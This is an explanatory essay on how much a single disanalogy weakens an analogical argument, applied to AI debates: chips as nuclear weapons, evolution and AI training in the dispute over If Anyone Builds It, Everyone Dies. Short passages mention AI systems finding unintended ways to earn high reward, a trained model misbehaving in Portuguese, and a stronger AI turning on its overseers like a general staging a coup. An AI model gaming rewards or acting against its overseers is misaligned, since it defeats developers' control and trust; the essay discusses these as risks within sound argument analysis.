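# How far a single disanalogy should undermine an analogical argument about AI

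## How an argument from analogy works and what a disanalogy is

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, on the ground that the two are alike. Such arguments are common in debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The systems in dispute are new or do not exist yet, so people compare them with natural selection, nuclear weapons or human workers. A disanalogy is a known difference between the two cases. Pointing one out is the usual reply to an argument from analogy, but it is hard to judge how much the difference weakens the argument.

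Two chief executives provided an example in 2026. At the World Economic Forum in January, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, said it would be a big mistake to ship Nvidia's H200 processors to China, a sale the American government had moved to allow. OODA Loop's *Anthropic CEO Says AI Chip Sales to China Like Selling Nukes* quotes him as saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also put the United States "many years ahead of China" in chipmaking. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, later called the analogy "stupid" in a talk to Stanford students, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and that he recommends them to his own family, but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anyone.

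The difference is real. Whether it damages Amodei's argument depends on what the argument was, and his one sentence leaves most of that unstated.

### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. S resembles T in certain known ways.
2. S has a further feature, Q.
3. So T has Q as well, or something like Q.

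S is the source, T is the target, and Q is the projected feature. Both premises can be true while T lacks Q, so at best they give the conclusion some support.

Amodei's sentence fits this form because he used the comparison to support the claim that the sale would be a mistake. Walton and Hyra (2018) observe in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts* that merely pointing out a likeness does not make an argument. A remark that does only this has no conclusion for a disanalogy to undermine.

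The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), set such arguments out in a table with one column for each case. Amodei's argument, with the steps he left out filled in, looks like this:

| | Nuclear weapons (source) | Advanced AI chips (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | They add to the military strength of a state that has them | So do these, through intelligence analysis, autonomous systems and simulations |
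| Positive analogy | The seller makes better ones than the buyer | The United States is years ahead of China, by Amodei's estimate |
| Negative analogy | They serve only as weapons | They also serve science, research and business |
| Negative analogy | A few states have them | A billion people have Nvidia GPUs, by Huang's count |
| Neutral analogy | Refusing to supply them slows a hostile state down | Disputed: Huang calls the export controls on chips a failure |
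| Projected feature | Selling them to a hostile state endangers the seller | Therefore selling them to China endangers the United States |

The terms "positive analogy" and "negative analogy" come from the economist John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where they mean the resemblances and the differences between the things compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses "neutral analogy" for facts about the source when nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. Keynes also separated the known negative analogy from the total negative analogy, which includes differences not yet discovered. A disanalogy belongs to the known negative analogy. For AI systems that nobody has built yet, the neutral analogy may be the largest of the three categories, and later discoveries can move any fact in it to the positive or negative analogy.

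Each row shows a likeness or a difference between the cases, and each column shows the relations within one case. The most important relation is the connection, which is whatever links the shared features to the projected feature in the source. In the left-hand column, the sale is dangerous because the weapons strengthen a hostile state. An argument can have many shared features and still lack a connection. The philosopher Thomas Reid noted in 1785 that the other planets resemble the Earth in circling the sun, turning on an axis and, in several cases, having moons, and he thought it "not unreasonable" that they too had inhabitants. But these similarities do little to explain why the Earth has inhabitants.

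### Hume's answer and Hesse's

The philosopher David Hume gave the older of two classical answers to how much one difference should count, in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). Philo, the dialogue's sceptic, is attacking the argument that the universe resembles a machine and so must have had an intelligent maker. If you depart at all from the similarity of the cases, he says, "you diminish proportionably the evidence". His examples go from strong evidence to weak. Anyone who has learned that blood circulates in human beings will not doubt that it circulates in the next person. Its circulation in frogs and fishes creates a strong presumption that it circulates in humans too. Its circulation in animals is much weaker evidence that sap circulates in plants, and more accurate experiments showed that those who hastily drew that conclusion were mistaken.

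By this standard, Huang's point about the billion owners weakens Amodei's argument somewhat. Every other difference does too, and larger ones weaken it more. But it is hard to say what makes a difference large. Two H200 processors differ in when and where they were made, and nobody would trust a test of one any less as a guide to the other because of that. Keynes remarks that people very confidently dismiss mere position in time and space as irrelevant.

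The Stanford Encyclopedia rejects a rule under which an analogy's support for its conclusion rises with the number of likenesses and falls with the number of differences, because some likenesses and differences have no bearing on the conclusion. It gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour are commonly found in groups, but it would be absurd to infer from these shared properties that congruent line segments are too.

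Philo later qualifies his slogan by saying that any change of circumstances raises a doubt, and that it takes new experiments to prove the new circumstances "of no moment or importance". A difference can therefore turn out not to weaken the analogy, but Philo expects the person drawing the analogy to show this. In the AI case, often nobody can run the necessary experiment yet.

Hesse held that an analogical argument is unacceptable if any essential property or causal relation of the source has turned out to be missing from the target. Her example is the theory of heat, which physicists developed with the help of an analogy between heat and a flowing fluid. They later discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. Because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, Hesse held that this discovery alone made the analogy unacceptable, whatever likenesses remained.

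She never defines "essential", though she suggests that a property is essential if it is closely causally connected to the known similarities. She also doesn't give a way to measure how much support an acceptable analogy provides. Her answer therefore conflicts with Hume's less than it seems to, because he is judging how strong the evidence is, while she is deciding whether to count it as evidence.

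### Why "essential" depends on the argument

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, thinks Hesse was on the right track but objects that her condition tests whether two things differ essentially without regard to what anyone wants to infer from the comparison. He gives a counterexample from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume.

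Boxes differ from rectangles in ways that seem essential, since they have a third dimension, faces, and an enclosed volume. If any essential difference between the two shapes were enough to defeat every analogy between them, the analogy would give no support to the guess about the cube. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, looks instead at the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y and the perimeter is fixed, then x + y = c for some constant c, and the area is x(c − x). The derivative, c − 2x, is zero when x = c/2, so y is also c/2 and the rectangle is a square.

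The proof depends on the formulas for area and perimeter, on the perimeter staying constant, and on the rule that finds a maximum from a derivative. Boxes have corresponding formulas, and a corresponding rule exists for functions of two variables. Nothing that the proof needs is known to be missing, so the guess is a reasonable one. It is also correct. If the edges satisfy x + y + z = c, the volume xy(c − x − y) is greatest when all three equal c/3. (The Stanford Encyclopedia states the example with the surface area held fixed, and the cube wins on that version too.)

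The difference in dimensions was harmless to the argument about the largest shape, but it defeats a similar argument about doubling. Doubling the sides of a square multiplies its area by four. Someone who inferred by analogy that doubling the edges of a cube multiplies its volume by four would be wrong, because the factor of four depends on there being exactly two dimensions to double. A cube has three, so its volume is multiplied by eight.

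Bartha accordingly puts two conditions on a good analogical argument:

- **Prior association.** There must be a clear connection, in the source, between the shared features and the projected feature.
- **Potential for generalisation.** There must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the target.

To test an argument from analogy, one lists the features of the source on which the connection depends. At least one must have a known counterpart in the target. A feature known to lack a counterpart is a critical disanalogy and defeats the argument, but a feature whose counterpart is simply unknown does not. The connection can be a cause, as Hesse required, but it can also be a proof, as in the geometrical case, or a correlation. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Points attracted the "electrical fluid" of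 the laboratory, and lightning shared twelve listed properties with that fluid. He knew of no cause linking those twelve properties to the attraction.

An argument that passes the test has a conclusion worth investigating. The test does not establish how probable that conclusion is, which was part of what Hume was asking.

Huang's objections fare differently when this test is applied to the chips. In the nuclear case, selling endangers the seller because it gives the buyer military power that the buyer could not easily get elsewhere. Huang's point about the billion owners barely weakens that reasoning. Most of them have a graphics card in an ordinary computer, whereas the H200 is a processor for data centres, and an army can use it however popular graphics cards are. In another reply, quoted by NDTV, Huang said that the computing capacity in question was "abundantly available in China". If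 that is right, a sale gives the buyer little that it lacks, and the difference comes much closer to being critical. Amodei's estimate of the American lead suggests otherwise, so the dispute becomes one about the supply of chips. The chips' civilian uses are a separate reason to sell, but they do not reduce the danger.

### How developers train language models

Many of the differences cited between AI and its supposed precedents concern how developers make AI systems, and finding the connection in these cases takes some knowledge of training. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its core is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together determine the output for any given input. Developers start with more or less random values for these numbers and let a training procedure change them, rather than writing the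 model's behaviour into them by hand.

**Gradient descent** is the usual procedure. Developers first define a loss, a single number that is high when the output is bad and low when it is good. The computer then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. These slopes make up the gradient. Each parameter then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

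new value = old value − step size × slope

A toy network might have a single parameter w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 1, the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56. Further steps bring w closer to 3. A large model has billions of parameters or more, and training adjusts them over a huge number of steps, each computed from a batch of examples. These adjustments directly change the numbers that store what the model has learned. Natural selection cannot directly change what an animal learns, because learning during the animal's lifetime is not written into the genome it passes on (the genome bottleneck).

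Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. The model is given a very large body of mostly human text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and is trained to predict each token from those before it. It gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For example, a probability of 0.1 means a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 means a loss of about 0.7. Good prediction requires grammar, a great deal of factual knowledge, and some grasp of how different kinds of people write and argue, so models acquire these during pretraining. The loss measures only prediction, so a model is also trained to predict false sentences that many people write.

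**Reinforcement learning** usually comes later. The model produces whole answers or carries out tasks, and a reward signal scores the results. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates their ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Because nobody has to supply a correct answer for the model to copy, it can arrive at methods that appear nowhere in its training text, including ways of getting a high score that its developers did not intend.

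Pretraining and reinforcement learning both normally use gradient descent, but the training signal comes from human text in pretraining and from a reward in reinforcement learning. An argument that depends on AI systems having learned from human text therefore depends mainly on pretraining, and its strength may change as developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

### The steps of the judgement

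Someone who has an analogical argument about AI and a difference to set against it can take the questions in this order, since each answer narrows the next question:

1. Establish what the analogy is meant to show. An argument that a danger deserves investigation needs less support than an argument that the danger is probable.
2. Test whether the difference matters to the conclusion. This means finding the connection in the source and asking whether the difference removes something on which it depends.
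3. Decide whether the difference cancels, reduces or reverses the support. It may take away a reason for the conclusion (an undercutting defeater) or give a reason to think the conclusion false (a rebutting defeater).
4. Check which way the difference points. Some differences make the conclusion more likely in the target than it was in the source.
5. Check whether the difference will last. What is true of present AI systems may not be true of those that the argument concerns.
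6. Combine what remains with other analogies and with the rest of the evidence, watching for comparisons that all share one flaw.

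## Establish what the analogy is meant to show

One comparison can support several conclusions, and a difference that ruins one of them may leave the others alone. Before anyone had built an aeroplane, a person watching birds could have drawn at least three conclusions about flying machines:

- A machine heavier than air can fly.
- Engineers who keep trying will probably build one.
- It will fly by flapping its wings, and it will carry no more than a large bird can.

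Birds have muscles and feathers and machines don't, but that hardly matters to the claim that a heavy machine can fly. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so weight alone does not rule out flight. A difference would defeat this claim only if it made flight impossible for machines. The claim about the engineers is easier to weaken. For much of the nineteenth century, engines were too heavy for the power they produced, which was a good reason to doubt that anyone would succeed soon. The claim about flapping and carrying was wrong, since aeroplanes have fixed wings and can carry hundreds of people.

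An analogy can be meant to show that something is possible, that it is likely, or that it will happen in a given way or to a given degree. One real instance can support a claim of possibility despite many differences. A claim of likelihood needs more support, because the same causes must usually produce the result in cases like the target. A quantitative claim is fragile, because the causes must be about as strong in the target as in the source, and almost any relevant difference can change their strength.

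Suppose that eight in ten AI systems trained by some method picked up a goal their developers did not want, and someone infers that the next system probably will too. But the next system's developers have a new test, which lets them find and remove some of the unwanted goals.

| Share of unwanted goals the test removes | Chance that one remains | "The chance is 80%" | "It is more likely than not" | "It can happen" |
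|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | True | True | True |
| A quarter | 60% | False | True | True |
| Half | 40% | False | False | True |
| All | 0% | False | False | False |

A test that removes half of the unwanted goals refutes two of these conclusions but not the last. We can't tell whether it undermines the analogy until we know which conclusion the analogy was meant to support.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from evolution

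A 2025 dispute depended on this point. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year. "It" is superintelligence, AI that is smarter and more capable than humans. Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", is about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares use biological evolution to warn against the intuition, described in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with friendly AI.

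Yudkowsky and Soares expect the link between what developers train an AI for and what it ends up caring about to be complicated and hard to predict, and they draw an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, and a taste for sugar helped our ancestors do so. People who inherited that taste have since invented ice cream and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, as well as birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted these inventions from the selection pressure alone.

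The evolution example gives good support to a claim about what is possible. One contributor to the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* writes that the example was originally meant to point out that selecting for success at something doesn't necessarily produce things that want it. Humans are a real instance of this, however much evolution differs from AI training. To show that the same thing can't happen in AI training, a critic would need to find a difference that guarantees the resulting goals match the training target.

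The sucralose example gives less support to claims about how harmful the mismatch will be. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* accepts that a liking for sucralose would be hard to predict from first principles. But in rich societies the taste for sugar makes people obese, which harms their health and fertility. A sweetener without the calories brings them closer to what natural selection favours, and nobody is failing to reproduce because of it. Birth control is a better example of a harmful mismatch, since it directly reduces the number of descendants.

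Reviewers also disagreed about the scope of the book's conclusion. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes the book to claim that AI systems will be seriously misaligned no matter how developers train them. *Book Review*, published on the forum LessWrong, reads the book's title as the narrower claim that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, using anything close to current techniques. A new and much better training method would refute the broader claim but not the narrower one. The LessWrong reviewer agrees with the narrower claim, except that he would put "probably" before "dies".

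### MacAskill's list of differences

The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed the book on X. He accepted the comparison with evolution as a way to give a layperson the gist of AI training, and to show that training does not automatically produce the intended behaviour in unfamiliar situations. He rejected it as a guide to how difficult alignment is. His most basic objection was that evolution wasn't trying, in any meaningful sense, to produce beings that would maximise their reproductive success in new environments. AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. He added four things that developers can do and evolution could not:

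- They can watch an AI system in a very wide range of environments, including some chosen to provoke bad behaviour.
- They can shape an individual mind in fine detail throughout training, whereas evolution had to pick among genomes that produce minds.
- They can use interpretability tools, which partly reveal what is going on inside a neural network.
- They can train away from a general desire to replicate or gain power, which evolution strongly rewarded.

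These are real differences, and they all point towards alignment being easier for AI developers than it was for evolution. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied on LessWrong that MacAskill had misread what the comparison was for. In Gillen's reading, it supports one premise of a longer argument. Slightly condensed, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training produces preferences in complicated ways that nobody understands well. (The support is evolution, together with a series of examples from existing AI systems.)
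2. Some of these complications are hard to spot.
3. Some of them are hard to patch.
4. Some appear only after a system has done a great deal of thinking and learning, or has reflected on itself and corrected itself, or has built new AI systems.
5. So removing all the complications is unrealistically difficult, and nobody should attempt it with anything like the present level of understanding.

Premise 1 alone supports only the modest conclusion that alignment is not trivial. Premises 1 to 3 together support the conclusion that it has some intermediate degree of difficulty. The strong conclusion in step 5 also requires premise 4, and the claim in the book's title requires further premises, including that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

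Once the argument is in this form, each difference can be matched to the premises it touches:

| MacAskill's difference | Premises it touches |
|---|---|
| Developers aim at good behaviour in new situations | 1 (how training produces preferences) |
| They can watch the system in many environments | 2 (spotting complications) |
| They can shape one mind in fine detail | 1 and 3 (how training produces preferences, and patching) |
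| They can look inside the network | 2 (spotting complications) |
| They can train away from a desire for power | 1 and 3 (how training produces preferences, and patching) |

Gillen matches the differences to the premises in another way. He says the four abilities could bear on premises 2 and 3, but none of MacAskill's differences directly addresses premise 1, because premise 1 is about a single training run. He later explained that by a single run he meant gradient descent on a training set, with nobody examining the results and making adjustments. On that definition, inspecting the network falls outside premise 1. He says the same of shaping a mind in fine detail, but this is less convincing. Gradient descent shapes a mind in fine detail whether or not anyone examines the results, and evolution has no equivalent because of the genome bottleneck. Developers also choose, before a run starts,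 what it will reward.

Still, these differences weaken premise 1 only to a limited extent. Finer control may bring a system's preferences closer to what its developers want without giving them a good understanding of how those preferences arise. Premise 1 also has support that doesn't come from evolution. Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) restates the argument without evolution, starting from the strange and conflicting drives he sees in existing models. His example is a model that researchers have carefully trained to behave well but that misbehaves as soon as users switch to Portuguese. If such examples are typical, premise 1 is supported even without the analogy to evolution.

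The differences matter more to premises 2 and 3. By Gillen's account, chapter 4 gives a few brief examples to support the claim that some complications are hard to spot, and no support for the claim that some are hard to patch. MacAskill's list directly challenges both claims. Gillen defends them by arguing that the book's examples of unintended behaviour in language models show current methods of detection and repair failing. Those examples are evidence about AI, so this part of the dispute doesn't depend on how closely AI training resembles evolution.

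Gillen points out that none of the differences is meant to answer premise 4. Testing in many environments might answer part of it, if developers let a system think for long enough during the tests. MacAskill gives his main answer elsewhere in his review, in a passage Bensinger quotes. He expects people to align AI systems in stages, with each generation helping to align a slightly stronger one. Bensinger responds with the analogy of a general who receives one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, tests done while the general is too weak to stage a coup don't reliably show what he will do once he can. They disagree about whether evidence from weak systems carries over to strong ones, and how well the evolution analogy fits would not settle that.

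### The rejoinder to Gillen

Gillen's reply depends on a distinction between one training run and the whole process of developing an AI system, and another participant in his thread doubted that the book makes it. Yudkowsky and Soares "were absolutely not precise" about the distinction, this critic wrote. The critic thought that was excusable in a popular book, but that it was unfair to demand a precision from MacAskill that they had not shown. The critic also thought that very few readers would confidently interpret the argument as Gillen did, and that if it concerned only a single run, Yudkowsky and Soares should have explained what happens when developers can examine the results and make changes.

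Gillen admitted he didn't remember such an account in the book either, but thought a general audience could do without it. A reader who already accepts that strange goals are hard to detect from behaviour, and that repairs often fail in new situations, can work out what happens when developers examine and adjust an AI. But MacAskill disputes both of those claims, which are premises 2 and 3. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier similarly complained that the book as a whole contains "premises that aren't fully explained".

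Gillen's reconstruction is the better argument, and anyone who wants to know whether alignment is difficult should answer that version. Gillen's reply is weaker as a charge that MacAskill misrepresented the book, because readers have to supply much of the structure. Gillen called the reconstruction an honest guess that was "pretty likely to be wrong".

### Attacking a stronger claim and retreating to a weaker one

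A critic can go wrong by attacking a stronger claim than anyone made. Critics make this mistake if they argue that evolution differs from gradient descent and conclude that AI systems will reliably want what their developers train them to want. The differences may show that evolution is a poor guide to how large the problem is, but the possibility claim requires only that mismatches can occur. Gillen accuses MacAskill of the related error of treating the comparison as though it had to support the book's strong conclusion on its own.

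MacAskill had a reason to address the strong conclusion. In a comment on Bensinger's reply, he wrote that the book's core message "is not saying merely 'AI x-risk is worryingly high'" (x-risk is short for existential risk). He would not have disputed that milder claim, since his own estimate of the risk, given on a podcast, was between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on the definition. In an exchange that Bensinger published, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agreed that the book emphasised a much stronger claim, and thought it reasonable for MacAskill to respond to that claim. A critic can fairly ask how much of a strong conclusion an analogy supports, but then has to examine the other premises before rejecting the conclusion.

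Defenders of an analogy can make the opposite error. They use the analogy to support a strong conclusion, retreat to a weaker one when someone points out a difference, and return to the strong one when the critic has gone. This is often called a motte-and-bailey argument. For example, someone might tell an audience that AI will turn against its makers because humans "turned against" evolution, and then, when challenged, say that evolution only shows that training can have surprising results.

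Narrowing a claim is not always a retreat of this kind. Bensinger says that evolution illustrates one specific point, that the link between a training target and the final goals of a much smarter mind is complex and contingent by default. He denies that the argument was ever "evolution didn't align us, therefore humans won't align AI". *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page in the book's online supplement, also states the main argument without evolution: researchers will probably succeed in building AI far smarter than any human, current methods give people little control over where it steers the future, and most of the possible directions are bad. A defender may give evolution a small role if other premises provide the rest of the support and the defender is willing to argue for them.

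A sign of retreat is that the defender's confidence stays the same while the support for it shrinks. MacAskill pressed Bensinger on this after Bensinger wrote that present alignment work is insufficient. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all such work would be insufficient, even with help from advanced AI, that only a worldwide moratorium could make a meaningful difference. Pointing out that "insufficient" is a weaker claim than "irrelevant" would not answer him, because the case for a moratorium still depends on a strong claim. A defender who weakens the claim at every challenge also invites the complaint that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

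Authors can avoid much of this by stating at the start how strong their conclusion is. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book against another reviewer by saying that it argues for the claim in its title, not that readers should be more than 90 per cent confident in that claim. He thought a non-expert who finished it as pessimistic as the authors would be making a mistake. One reader replied that the introduction could then have said that the book would explain why superintelligence might cause human extinction, but was too short to explain fully why the authors were almost certain that it would.

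## Test whether the difference matters to the conclusion

A doctor who has seen a drug work in one patient may expect it to work in the next. The next patient's different surname is no objection, but her taking another medicine may be a serious one. A critic comparing any two things can find any number of differences that, like the surname, don't affect the conclusion.

### Why counting differences does not work

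The philosopher Nelson Goodman argues against measuring similarity by counting shared properties in his 1970 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He points out that everything is similar to everything else if sharing one property is enough, and that no two things are similar if they must share all their properties. He also argues that the number of shared properties can't make one pair more alike than another, because any two things have exactly as many properties in common as any other two.

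The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a version of this and called it the theorem of the ugly duckling because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are just as similar as two swans are (quoted in Blumson 2022, *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*).

Suppose the universe contains only four things: AI training, natural selection, a clock and the tide. A property, for this purpose, is any way of dividing the four into those that have it and those that lack it. Each thing either has the property or lacks it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties. One belongs to AI training and natural selection alone, and we could call it "works by small improvements". Another belongs to AI training and the clock alone, and we could call it "made by people". A third belongs to AI training and the tide alone, and English has no handy name for it. For AI training and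 natural selection, the 16 divide up like this:

| | The things that have the property | Number of properties |
|---|---|---|
| Both have it | These two alone; with the clock; with the tide; all four | 4 |
| Only AI training has it | AI training alone; with the clock; with the tide; with both | 4 |
| Only natural selection has it | Natural selection alone; with the clock; with the tide; with both | 4 |
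| Neither has it | Nothing; the clock; the tide; the clock and the tide | 4 |

The two share four properties, jointly lack four and differ on eight. AI training and the tide give the same numbers, and so does every other pair. Whichever pair we choose, each of the two remaining things can have a property or lack it, which makes four possibilities for every row. With n things in the universe, each row contains 2ⁿ⁻² properties. (Goodman leaves out the property that nothing has, so by his count there are 15 properties and the pair jointly lacks three.)

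Blumson measures resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. Here the result is 4/12, or one third, for every pair, so every pair is equally alike. Some philosophers have accepted something close to this conclusion. Blumson quotes James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who call classifying living things by overall similarity hopeless, because a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee would all be equally alike.

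It is tempting to object that "belongs to AI training and the tide alone" is not a proper property, and that we should count only simple ones. But which properties are simple depends on the vocabulary we start with:

| | Made by people | Works by small improvements | Has both of these or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection | No | Yes | No |
| Clock | Yes | No | No |
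| Tide | No | No | Yes |

AI training agrees with natural selection on one of the two properties "made by people" and "works by small improvements", and with the tide on neither. If we replace "works by small improvements" with the property in the last column, AI training agrees with the tide on one property and with natural selection on neither. The last column looks artificial because we defined it as having both or neither of the other two properties, but someone who started with "made by people" and the last column could define "works by small improvements" in the same way.

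*Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) treats the ugly duckling theorem as one case of a general dependence on language. Another is Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds, where "grue" means green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the ordinary vocabulary. We prefer it because of what we know about clocks, tides and emeralds.

### Where the weights come from

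Blumson's own solution is to keep counting shared properties but weight each by how natural or important it is. As an invented example, suppose "works by small improvements" has a weight of 9 and every other property has a weight of 1. AI training and natural selection then score 12/20, or 0.6, while AI training scores only 0.2 with either the clock or the tide. If "made by people" also gets a weight of 9, the score for AI training and natural selection falls to 12/28, or about 0.43. People who disagree about the evolution analogy can agree on every property in the table and still disagree about the weights.

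Goodman doubted that weighting properties by importance would help philosophers much, because importance changes with the person and the occasion. A bystander at an airport may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, but the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers about its owner and destination. He also imagined three glasses containing water, hydrochloric acid, and water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The plain water and the acid look most alike because both are colourless, but for a thirsty person the two glasses of water are more similar.

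This difficulty is serious for anyone who wants to know how alike two things are in general, but much less serious for an argument from analogy, because the argument has a stated conclusion. If the conclusion is that a glass is safe to drink from, the acid matters and the dye doesn't, because water is safe because of what it contains and not because of its colour.

Courts apply a similar test when deciding whether to follow a precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1932 case in which the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a consumer who became ill from a dead snail in the bottle. The court argued that a manufacturer must take reasonable care when carelessness could foreseeably harm a consumer who has no chance to examine the product first. A later court applied the principle to engineers whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. Lifts and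 ginger beer have almost nothing in common, but none of their differences affected the reasoning. The principle did not apply, however, to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. Although a crane resembles a lift much more than ginger beer does, this one difference removed part of the reason for the duty.

### Who has to show that the difference is relevant

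Critics and defenders of an analogy often agree that a difference exists but disagree about who should explain why it matters. In *Analogical Arguments*, Macagno, Walton and Tindale list standard questions for testing an argument from analogy, including whether there are "important differences" between the two cases. They acknowledge that these questions don't settle what makes a difference important.

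Hume's Philo puts the burden of showing that a difference doesn't matter on the person drawing the analogy. This is partly fair, since that person is asking others to believe something. But there are always more differences, so a critic could easily keep naming them and the arguer would never finish explaining them away.

Hesse places more of the burden on the critic, who has to show that something essential is missing from the target. John Stuart Mill was generous to likenesses in a similar way, because he held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. These rules let people use analogies where they know little about the target. They also reward people for saying little about the source. If nobody explains why the Earth has life, a critic can't show that any difference between the Earth and Mars removes the cause, and each newly discovered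 moon adds a likeness that nobody knows to be irrelevant. (Mill himself appears to have rejected Reid's argument for life on other planets, on the ground that we are ignorant of too many properties that might matter.)

It is better for the two sides to take turns:

1. The arguer states the connection, which means saying why the source has the projected feature.
2. The critic names a difference and says which part of the connection it removes.
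3. The arguer shows that the connection survives without that part or that the target has a substitute for it, or else gives up or weakens the conclusion.

Each side then has to supply only what it can reasonably be expected to know. The arguer, who chose the source, should be able to say why it supports the conclusion, and the critic should be able to say why the difference they raise is a problem. The second step rules out irrelevant differences, such as the patient's surname.

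Macagno and colleagues discuss an old argument from Boethius that a city should not choose its rulers by lot, because nobody appoints a ship's pilot by lot. They suggest that the two cases belong together because both rulers and pilots have a responsibility towards other people that calls for skill. A critic could object that ships float and cities don't, but that difference has no bearing on whether rulers need skill. A relevant objection would be that governing mostly means choosing between people's interests and takes no special skill. The arguer must then show that governing does take skill, or find another reason against the lottery.

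An arguer should not benefit from skipping the first step. Until someone states the connection, a critic can reasonably name any difference that looks like it might matter and ask for an explanation. The critic can do the same if the stated connection is too vague for any difference to remove it, such as "powerful things are dangerous".

This arrangement fails when nobody knows the connection. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine as possible treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and it turned out to be an effective painkiller. Pharmacologists did not yet know how morphine relieves pain, so Schaumann could not have completed the first step, and a critic who pointed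 out that meperidine is a different molecule could not have completed the second. The effect on the mice was still a good reason to test the drug, and the difference in molecules was a good reason to do so before prescribing it.

In such cases people have to rely on experience of how often drugs that share an unusual effect have shared others, and how often a change in the molecule has made a difference. Schaumann could also run the experiment. With AI systems that nobody has built yet, there may be no such record and no possible experiment. An unexplained difference should then reduce confidence in the conclusion without defeating the argument, and confidence should fall further when the arguer understands the source case poorly.

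### Three tests for a difference

A critic at the second step can start by asking whether the difference removes part of the connection. Some people think of AI as a tool like Google Maps, and argue that the tools we design don't spin out of control. The connection is that engineers decide what a program should do and write code that makes it do that, so the program does roughly what they decided. The researcher Ajeya Cotra objected in a podcast interview that developers don't produce AI systems by working out what the system should look like and then writing the code that determines it. This difference removes the part where engineers write code that makes the program do what they decided, so it is a critical disanalogy.

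A reader can also check whether cases within the source that lack the feature still show the result. Suppose someone argues that laboratories have let dangerous pathogens escape, so AI developers will sometimes lose control of their systems too. A critic replies that pathogens spread from person to person and AI systems don't. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, although anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another. Contagion therefore isn't necessary for an accidental release or for deaths from one.

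The Sverdlovsk example doesn't help someone who concludes that a single escape could become a worldwide disaster. Contagion is how a small outbreak becomes a pandemic, so this arguer needs to find something in AI that could also make a small incident spread. The test is also limited, because such a case shows only that the result can occur without the feature. The feature may still make the result more common or more severe. And if the analogy draws on a single event, there may be no other cases to check.

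Finally, critics can ask whether they would accept the same difference as an objection to an analogy they like. Someone who dismisses the evolution analogy because AI systems aren't alive, but then says they will be like loyal dogs, must either accept that being alive matters to both comparisons or explain why it matters only to the first. This test can reveal inconsistency, but an inconsistent critic may still be right about the difference. It is most useful for checking one's own objections.

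### Chimpanzees, golden retrievers and aliens

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made this kind of charge in 2024 against people who think AI is dangerous. He said they readily criticise comparisons with toasters and Google Maps but don't hold frightening comparisons to the same standard. One of his examples was another remark by Cotra, who had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee. The baby may be charming, but however well you raise it, it could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had picked a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been "equally valid". He agreed that the chimpanzee comparison shows misalignment is logically possible, but denied that it shows misalignment is plausible.

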